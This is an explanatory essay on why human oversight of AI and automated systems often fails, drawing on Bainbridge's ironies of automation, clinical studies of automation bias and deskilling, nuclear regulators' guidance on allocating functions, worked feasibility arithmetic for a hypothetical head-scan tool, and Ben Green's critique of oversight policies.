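Bainbridge's most serious point is that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she writes. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the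 least practice.

Bainbridge's argument about logic is strongest when the person and the machine do the same task with the same information. A radiologist is better placed to check the AI if they can open the patient's notes or last year's scan, which the AI never received. Checking can also be easier than doing the task. For example, a radiologist can look at a spot that the tool has marked as blood in a few seconds. But when the tool clears a scan, the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check it, so Bainbridge's argument applies almost unchanged.

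### What AI adds

The controllers Bainbridge wrote about followed rules that engineers had specified. An AI model's errors are often harder to recognise because they look like good answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), an AI system stated that a patient had a fever. The patient felt feverish, but the case description gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. One doctor spotted the mistake, which would have been easy to miss.

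ONR found that generative AI is also harder to check than a narrow system that marks defects on an image. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, José Daniel Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations may not help much. Many are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can raise trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

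An AI's behaviour can also change while its screen looks the same. The supplier may update the model, or the hospital may start to see different patients. Generative systems vary from one run to the next, and the system Everett and colleagues tested could suggest different diagnoses to different doctors for the same case. An overseer's knowledge of the tool can therefore go out of date. Suppose radiologists discover that the head-scan tool misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, and they start routinely checking there. After an update, the tool may find those bleeds but miss others elsewhere, while the radiologists keep checking the base of the skull.

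People and AI also adapt to each other within a single case. Everett and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The others wrote down their answers first, then pasted them into the system along with the case, but the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Asking doctors to answer first was meant to protect their independence, but giving the AI their answers seems to have made its analysis less independent.

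Bainbridge had already collected simpler examples of how helping one side changes what the other does. In one study, computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. She also wondered whether a very clear display might teach operators less about the plant, since they would hardly have to think about what they saw.

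### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias often works through *anchoring*, in which a person starts from the machine's answer and looks for reasons to keep it. Accepting the answer also saves effort. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

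A missing alert can mislead people as well. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This form of the bias is the more worrying one for the head-scan tool, because when the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist sees a scan with no mark on it.

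People also follow bad advice from other people. The same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general response to advice under uncertainty, though an AI system can give the same bad advice in every hospital that uses it.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult unaltered answers from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult answers in which the researchers had planted significant errors for three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional,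 but about 70% of the doctors chose to, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

Doctors given sound AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on half of their cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was probably larger on the cases with faulty advice, since the second group's average also includes cases with good advice. The trial had no group of doctors who had not taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so it does not show that the course was useless. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

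A better display may help more than training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

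*Complacency* is more about ceasing to check than about accepting a particular answer. It grows when a system has worked well for a long time and the person has other things to do. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe, who was streaming a television programme while the car drove itself, is an extreme case. A radiologist at the imaginary hospital could easily fall into a milder version. Almost all the scans that the tool clears really show no bleed, so a radiologist who barely glances at them will almost always be right. That daily experience makes reminders to stay alert less effective.

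### Needless distrust and alarm fatigue

People also reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose team had studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model did better than 78% of them by a standard measure of accuracy. Yet access to its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

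*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) describes a similar case. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI assigned a high probability to every severe case. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing at a rate of 20.6%, and with it they improved only slightly. Most of their errors involved an atypical form of the disease, and these persisted even when the AI indicated the right diagnosis.

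This is probably because doctors can inspect their own reasons for a judgment but not the AI's, so they see the AI's answer as a bare number and their own judgment as backed by evidence. One visible mistake by the AI may then outweigh many less noticeable successes. There is similar evidence from outside medicine. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. The judges may have had good reasons in some cases, since an overseer who never departed from the tool would serve no purpose.

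The same person can show both distrust and automation bias, and may overrule the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. A hospital therefore learns little from how often its doctors agree with a tool. If it urges them to be more sceptical, they may accept fewer errors but also reject more good advice.

*Alarm fatigue* is distrust caused by false alarms. Each one wastes time and leads people to assume that the next alarm probably means nothing. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The test did not measure how staff reacted, but a nurse who assumed that every alert was false would usually have been right. People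 who must approve an AI agent's requests dozens of times a day may likewise come to assume that a request probably needs no scrutiny.

More alarms can make this worse. Bainbridge accepted that operators need alarms for rare events, perhaps even "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse them.

### Confusion about modes, and failed handovers

Many automated systems have several modes, and the same button or lack of an alert can mean different things in each. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three people died. The NTSB found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic control of airspeed. The crew thought the automation was holding their speed and noticed too late that it was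 not.

An AI tool can cause the same confusion in a hospital. Suppose the hospital's safety officer has stopped the head-scan tool from reading scans from one machine. The list of unflagged scans now contains some that the tool has cleared and some that it has never examined. A night-shift radiologist who has not heard about the change will treat them all as cleared. According to a rule Bainbridge cites from research on computer aids, a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, just as members of a human team need to know who is responsible for what.

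Handover fails because, as Bainbridge argued, the person taking over lacks an up-to-date understanding of the situation, recent practice and time. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at that altitude.

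People may learn of a problem later when the automation is better at coping with it. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and she argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. AI systems often do not fail obviously. A language model usually writes just as fluently about a case it has misunderstood, so the doctor gets no sign that it is time to take over.

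### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills has some support in medicine, though the evidence conflicts. In the best-known study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They counted only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the rate for the 19 experienced doctors fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

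Sánchez treats this result as an early signal. The study was not randomised, the periods were short, and the patients or the season may have differed between them. Even if the drop was real, it might have come from how the centres organised their work rather than from the doctors' perception.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

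| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate without AI differed significantly between the first and last phases, although six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

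Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may be real but temporary. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but less so for one that keeps it, because its doctors would be at their weakest on a day when the tool fails.

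### Responsibility without real power

An organisation can also create a failure by making someone responsible for a result they cannot control. Bainbridge described monitoring as a very boring and very responsible job, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities the responsibility demands. Adelard's "liability sink" describes the same problem from the perspective of the organisation that benefits.

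The sepsis model shows that even a competent, attentive person can lack the power to oversee a system. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and they cannot tell from a few patients on one ward that a model misses two-thirds of cases, because finding that out takes data from the whole hospital.

The Tempe crash is a more mixed example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, but Uber had set the conditions under which she had to watch it.

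Sánchez describes a related problem for doctors, who may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article from September 2026 that Sánchez cites. Fear of blame could lead doctors to agree with AI because agreement is easier to defend, or to order extra tests to protect themselves, though Sánchez notes that nobody has tested the second possibility.

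### When the AI gets worse and nobody is told

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong on scattered cases. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied one that deteriorated. In the experiment, 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten, and 0% for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

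Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to classify the sound themselves first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. This is a *cognitive forcing* technique, which makes people think before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca and colleagues had found in a 2021 paper that such techniques can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI, so some of them must have overruled it when it was right. From the second block onwards they caught some of its errors and were more accurate than it was, but they were still less accurate than people working without it.

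Requiring participants to judge for themselves before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that the technique does harm. The gap arose when participants who had judged first changed their answers to match the AI's. Because the AI was wrong about every recording in that block, each of these changes replaced a correct answer that the participant had just reached by listening to the recording.

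Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that people who keep disagreeing with a system they believe to be 96% accurate may well conclude that the mistakes are their own. In the group that judged first, participants' accuracy without the AI held steady across the blocks, but their confidence fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

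Other evidence also gives little support for asking for a human judgment first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, those who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better. But that AI was very accurate, so a workflow that drew doctors towards its answers was bound to look good. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing a case from the person to the AI or the reverse.

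Asking people first may still have benefits. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take more time. It also leaves a record of what doctors conclude without the AI, so a hospital could notice if doctors and the AI began to disagree more often, even if no single doctor noticed. But a hospital should not count on the procedure itself to stop its doctors from following a faulty tool.

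### Overseers and discriminatory advice

EU law also relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights, so it matters whether they can spot unfair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

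The centre's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so that result does not necessarily mean that they obeyed it. Someone who accepts every recommendation and someone who ignores every recommendation both treat fair and unfair ones alike. Oversight works only if people reject the unfair ones more often, and in this experiment they did not. Ignoring a biased AI also leaves a person's own biases in place. EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias in decisions but did not eliminate it.

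Human oversight made shortlists fairer to women and men in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters who used AI recommendations. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 for fairness, where higher is fairer, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. The study attributes the improvement across stages mostly to how intensively the recruiters engaged with the candidates. A single decision rarely reveals discrimination, because a rejected applicant may have been weaker. Recruiters who compare many candidates therefore probably have a better chance of noticing a pattern than a loan officer with one file.

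### When a pair beats the better of the two

A human–AI pair may do worse than its stronger member alone if the person sometimes rejects good advice and sometimes follows bad advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that pairs on average did better than people alone but somewhat worse than the stronger member alone. Compared with the stronger member, pairs tended to do worse on tasks that involved decisions, and did better at creating content. They also tended to outperform the stronger member when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at telling when a suggestion is wrong.

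The heart-sound experiment does not fit that pattern. In its later blocks, people were better than the AI, yet people working with the AI still did worse than people working alone. This may be because the participants believed the system was excellent and had no way of knowing that it no longer was.

Later work has mostly confirmed that it is hard for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. The analysis by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that pairs outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In a 2024 randomised trial, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did much better by itself. Another trial, by Everett and colleagues, used the same cases but had the AI compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the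 differences, which helped considerably. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), GPT-5 also raised clinicians' accuracy in kidney medicine.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
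| Nephrology trial (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials scored diagnostic reasoning, while the nephrology trial counted how often the right diagnosis was among the top three, so results can be compared only within a row. Clinicians gained a lot in two of the three trials but scored below the AI's average in all three.

These results cast doubt on the idea that giving a person the final say always makes a system safer. On written cases like these, requiring doctors to follow the AI would have raised the average score. But an overseer's main job is to stop errors that do serious harm, and these averages don't show how often that happened. A doctor working with the AI can score lower overall than the AI alone and still prevent more of the worst outcomes. Written cases also come with the facts already gathered, so the AI doesn't have to question or examine a patient.

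### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

People probably do better at work than they did in these experiments. The researchers had the AI make errors far more often than a working product would: in 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment, three of six cases in the Pakistani trial, and all ten recordings in the last block of the heart-sound study. Nobody's health depended on the answers. Participants usually could not examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, which is how doctors catch many mistakes. In a Swedish trial of real breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

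Because of their high error rates, the experiments can't show how often AI misleads doctors in practice, but they can still estimate how often people catch an error once it occurs. Frequent errors may even be easier to catch, because they give people more chances to notice that the system is unreliable. A radiologist whose hospital's AI is wrong once in a hundred cases sees it get the other 99 right, and so has more reason to trust it. Schlicker and colleagues also expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in practice than in the quiet room they used for their study.

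The problem also appears in settings closer to real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based AI that made suggestions while doctors were talking to a simulated patient, and also found signs of over-reliance. The sepsis model's failures went unnoticed during routine use, and the Polish colonoscopies were performed on real patients.

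The Swedish trial is the best evidence that people and AI can work well together, but it tested a particular division of labour with a good AI system, not what happens when the AI deteriorates. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so the evidence for harm may look weak partly because few people have looked for it properly. The experiments probably overstate the damage AI errors cause on an ordinary day, but they give a hospital little reason to think its doctors would notice if the AI performed badly for a week.

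## Dividing the work between people and AI, and checking that oversight is possible

Engineers use the term *allocation of functions* for the decision about which tasks people do and which the machine does. This decision comes before anyone designs a screen or a training course. For example, when a hospital lets an AI tool decide which head scans can wait, somebody has to look for bleeds among the waiting scans.

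The designers start by describing the intended use and listing the functions it involves. They assign each function to people or to the AI. For each function assigned to the AI, they write down the monitoring task it creates for a person. Then they check whether people could perform those tasks in the time available and with the staff the organisation has.

### Describing the use and listing the functions

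CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC name five things that a description of an AI system may cover. The imaginary hospital could fill them in like this:

| What to describe | The head-scan tool |
|---|---|
| The capability the AI should provide | Finding fresh bleeds on emergency head scans, so that a radiologist sees those scans sooner |
| Which functions go to the AI and which to people | The AI marks suspected bleeds and orders the queue; radiologists write reports and doctors treat patients |
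| New jobs that the AI creates | Confirming marks, searching cleared scans, tracking the tool's errors |
| How people interact with the AI | Through marks on the image and a reordered reading list |
| Whether people can intervene | A radiologist can delete a mark or move a scan; the clinical director can switch the tool off |

The wording of the first row matters a great deal. If the purpose were "so that radiologists need not read scans without a bleed", the software could be identical, but nobody would look at the scans it cleared, and the hospital would rely on it to catch every bleed.

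The next step is to decide who does what. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list of what people and machines each do better, and designers have often given each function to whichever is better at it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC still mention relative strengths and weaknesses as a possible criterion. This comparison leaves out the effort of monitoring, however. The tool may well sort 200 scans faster and more consistently than a tired radiologist, but the hospital gains little if a radiologist then has to recheck the whole list.

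So the designers should write the monitoring task next to each function before they settle who performs it.

| Function | Who performs it | Monitoring task this creates |
|---|---|---|
| Reject blurred scans | Conventional software | A technician checks the rejection rate |
| Mark suspected bleeds | AI | A radiologist confirms or removes each mark |
| Clear the other scans | AI | A radiologist searches them for missed bleeds |
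| Order the reading queue | AI | A senior radiologist watches how long cleared scans wait |
| Write the report | Radiologist | None, though the AI's mark may sway the reader |
| Decide on treatment | Emergency doctor | None |

The third row covers the function whose failure can kill a patient, but a project team could easily leave it out. Nobody asked the supplier for a "clearing" feature, and on the screen it appears only as the absence of a mark.

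For each monitoring task, the nuclear regulators' paper suggests working out how much the person must know about the system, how they will monitor it, what the AI monitors about itself, and how anyone will know that they need to step in. For marked scans, the mark is the signal to step in, but cleared scans have no such signal.

The allocation can also change later. The regulators suggest that monitoring could lead an organisation to move functions back from the AI to people. A hospital, for example, can do this only if it still employs people who can perform the function. The regulators also suggest that organisations consider keeping a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI assists.

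### How much oversight a function needs

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI uses into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does on its own.

| | People decide with the AI's help | The AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it | Region 4: people may be unable to verify it in a reasonable time |
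| **Failure has little or no effect on them** | Region 1: developers may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to respond to faults |

An AI that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in region 3. People have time to check its work, but an unnoticed error could stay in the plant for years, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying every output. An AI that runs a control or protection algorithm belongs in region 4. Either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures. The regulators do not offer human checking as a third option.

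The chart is a rough aid, and the regulators do not claim that it measures risk. It is more useful for single functions than for whole products. When the head-scan tool marks a bleed, a radiologist looks at the mark before anyone treats the patient, so marking is in region 3. If the tool clears a scan and the scan then waits unread for most of the day, clearing is in region 4. A hospital that placed the whole tool in region 3 would put clearing in the wrong region.

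Adelard bases the amount of oversight on three factors, two of which, *criticality* and *autonomy*, correspond roughly to the axes of the chart. It says that oversight should be proportionate to the risk of failure and to how well the rest of the system can tolerate a failure, and that some functions are probably too critical for AI. For autonomy, it distinguishes AI that provides information, AI whose advice takes effect only if a person accepts it, AI with limited control over something like a single valve, and AI that plans complex actions by itself. As autonomy increases, oversight may be reduced to reading logs and auditing trends, and designers should then consider whether to reduce the autonomy.

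Adelard's third factor is the *human–AI interface*, which here includes logs and procedures as well as the screen. It determines how far an overseer can question an output. One function may be far easier to oversee than another that is equally critical and autonomous. For example, an overseer can question a mark on a scan more easily than the absence of one.

A better interface isn't always enough, though. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describe how regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical AI monitor for nuclear plant data. They concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high, and they wanted several independent layers of protection to remain the foundation.

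### Choosing between in command, in the loop and on the loop

The designers can now choose an arrangement for each function. They can start by asking what happens if the person does nothing, and whether that is better or worse than a wrong action.

Human-in-the-loop oversight, in which the system acts only with a person's approval, suits functions where a wrong action does more harm than a late one. Adelard considers this the most realistic arrangement for most uses of AI in the nuclear industry, but warns that it may not suit systems built for rapid decisions or large volumes of data. With large volumes, reviewers either slow the system down or approve actions without properly checking them.

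Human-on-the-loop oversight suits functions where delay is harmful and a person can easily reverse a mistake, such as moving a flagged scan to the top of the queue. A wrong flag makes other patients wait a few more minutes, but requiring approval for every flag would delay the 18 patients a day whose bleeds are correctly flagged. The drawback is that an error takes effect unless somebody notices it.

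Adelard uses "human-in-command" more narrowly than the EU's expert group did, to mean that the AI acts only when someone asks it to and performs only the tasks they specify. Adelard suggests this arrangement for more critical applications, or as an introductory phase before an AI system gets more autonomy. For example, a radiologist might ask the tool for a second opinion on a difficult scan. Used this way, the tool changes nothing without a person's knowledge, but it also can't speed up care for a patient whose scan nobody has opened.

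The hospital could oversee the two decisions differently. It could put radiologists on the loop for moving flagged scans up the queue and in the loop for clearing scans, so that no scan counts as clear until a radiologist has signed it off. Whether this design would work depends on how quickly the radiologists can act and how many scans they can read.

### The feasibility test: time before harm

Oversight of single outputs can prevent harm only if the person finishes before the harm becomes unavoidable:

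time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

The response times should come from trials with the people who will do the job, and should reflect their slow responses as well as their average ones. Boeing's assumption about MCAS did not account for a test pilot's slow response.

In offices and hospitals, most of the time it takes to notice a problem is usually spent waiting for someone to look. Suppose a patient with a fresh bleed must reach surgery within four hours of the scan (all figures here are illustrative). The tool wrongly clears the scan and sends it to the bottom of a six-hour queue. The plan then fails even if the radiologist makes no mistake. If a timer instead moves every unread scan to the top after one hour, the scan waits 60 minutes, the radiologist reads it in 4, reaching the emergency doctor takes 10, and preparing for surgery takes 45. The total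 is 119 minutes, about half of the time available.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) distinguishes AI inside a plant's control loop, where its output directly affects the plant in real time, from AI used offline, for instance to plan maintenance. Oversight should be easier offline because engineers have time to think through the implications of the output. He adds that offline AI can also come to affect real-time operation. A maintenance error may go unnoticed until operators have to deal with it in real time, and a system built for searching old incident reports may end up giving live advice in the control room. Either change would shorten the time before harm, so the test would need repeating.

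### The feasibility test: hours of work

Oversight that passes the timing check can still fail because there are too few people to do the work. The timer in the example only changes the order of the queue, so somebody still has to read the scans. For each monitoring task, the designers multiply the number of items by the minutes each takes. They then add up the results and compare the total with the organisation's staffed hours.

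At 4 minutes a scan, the 36 flagged scans take 2.4 hours a day and the 164 cleared ones take 10.9 hours. Suppose the hospital sets aside 3 hours a day for checking the tool. It could use those hours in the following ways, or set aside more.

| What radiologists check (illustrative figures) | Hours a day | Missed bleeds among the scans they read |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans only | 2.4 | 0 of 2 |
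| Flagged scans and 9 cleared scans picked at random | 3.0 | 0.1 of 2 on average |
| Flagged scans and half of the cleared scans | 7.9 | 1 of 2 on average |
| All 200 scans | 13.3 | 2 of 2 |

A manager who provides only enough radiologists to read the flagged scans will see a busy department that checks every alert on time. The radiologists may catch all 18 false alarms, but they can't catch the two missed bleeds because they never read those scans. The last column is also a best case, since a radiologist may still overlook a bleed in a scan they read.

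The random sample of nine does almost nothing to protect patients that day, but it helps people who review the tool over longer periods. A month of these samples would contain about three missed bleeds, which is enough to show that the tool misses some but too few to tell reliably whether it misses two a day or four.

The hospital could also have enough radiologist hours over the whole day and still fail the test every evening, because daily totals don't show peaks. Suppose 24 cleared scans arrive in each of three busy evening hours and one radiologist is on duty to read them. At 4 minutes each, the radiologist reads 15 an hour, so after three hours 27 scans are waiting and the next one to arrive will wait 108 minutes.

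This arithmetic can show that a plan is impossible, but a department with enough time and staff may still miss the AI's errors for the reasons found in experiments on automation bias. Only a trial that measures the detection rate can show whether the plan works. The arithmetic is still worth doing first because it takes an afternoon and costs almost nothing.

### What to do when the test fails

The most direct remedy is to pay for more hours, about ten a day in this case. If the organisation won't do that, it has to change what the AI does.

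The hospital can **slow the system down** by letting cleared scans keep their place in the queue, or by requiring a signature before the tool's output has any effect. In Adelard's terms, this scales down the autonomy. It gives people more time, but the hospital loses some or all of the speed that justified buying the tool.

**Simpler technology can limit an AI's outputs.** CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional systems can limit an AI's inputs and outputs, so that engineers can trust the surrounding system instead of the AI. If every output within the limits is safe, an AI error can't do harm and nobody has to catch it in time. Adelard's examples are software that caps a value and a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. Bye describes a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry. Bye says that limiting its inputs and outputs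 would let engineers test it for that one use, while back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences if it failed.

These bounds work for simple outputs, such as a flow rate, but Adelard doubts that they are feasible for complicated ones. It also points out that even a random number generator would be safe inside safe bounds, so the developer must still show that the AI is worth having.

The hospital could set a simple bound of this kind by letting the tool move scans up the queue but never mark one as clear. A radiologist would then read every scan, and the tool would affect only the order. This rule still carries some risk, because moving some patients up moves others back. If all 200 scans were waiting at once, putting the 36 flagged ones first could delay another scan by up to 2.4 hours.

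The hospital could narrow the tool's use by excluding patients on blood thinners, whose bleeds tend to grow faster. This would remove some of the cases in which harm comes soonest. It could also restrict the tool to scanners on which the hospital has tested it. People or simple software should enforce these limits.

**One option is not to deploy the AI.** The nuclear regulators accept that the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify. But they also say that using AI to take workers out of a hazardous task in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, may be worth some risk of failure because it reduces the workers' radiation dose. Leaving AI out has drawbacks too, and the fair comparison is with how the work goes now. If the hospital's radiologists already find some bleeds too late because of long queues, an imperfect tool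 might still help.

Failing the test therefore doesn't always rule out the AI. The designers should estimate the risk as if there were no human check, then ask whether the remaining controls are good enough.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that governments routinely skip this kind of check. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasize that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

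Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies justify the use of risky algorithms on the ground that people will catch and correct the errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when they receive explanations.
3. So the policies don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They also do harm, because the promise makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the front-line staff who use them.

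Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

The second premise is open to objection because it generalises from particular tasks and designs. People who can't spot a biased risk score may still be good at recognising when an AI has marked a harmless calcification as blood. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could present evidence that its own arrangement works. The objection therefore limits the scope of his pessimism but doesn't weaken his case for requiring evidence.

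A different reply is that institutions consist of people too. Reviewers can be rushed, poorly informed or too trusting, and a review before adoption can't catch a tool that gets worse a year later. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and concludes that organisations should plan for it, much as democracies set up checks on officials they don't fully trust. This seems compatible with Green's view. Organisations need a review before adoption, people who monitor the system afterwards, and someone who checks those people's work.

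Defenders of oversight can also argue that a weak check is better than none, as long as the hospital doesn't drop a stronger control because of it. If rereading finds one of the day's two missed bleeds, one patient is better off. But Green expects organisations to drop stronger controls when a weak one exists, as Uber did with the Volvo's automatic braking.

Finally, people may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want to explain their case to an official who can change the decision. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but not for counting the official's presence as a safety measure.

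Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it applies equally to private hospitals and banks. His broader pessimism is justified for designs that require people to review more than they can or to judge what they can't see.

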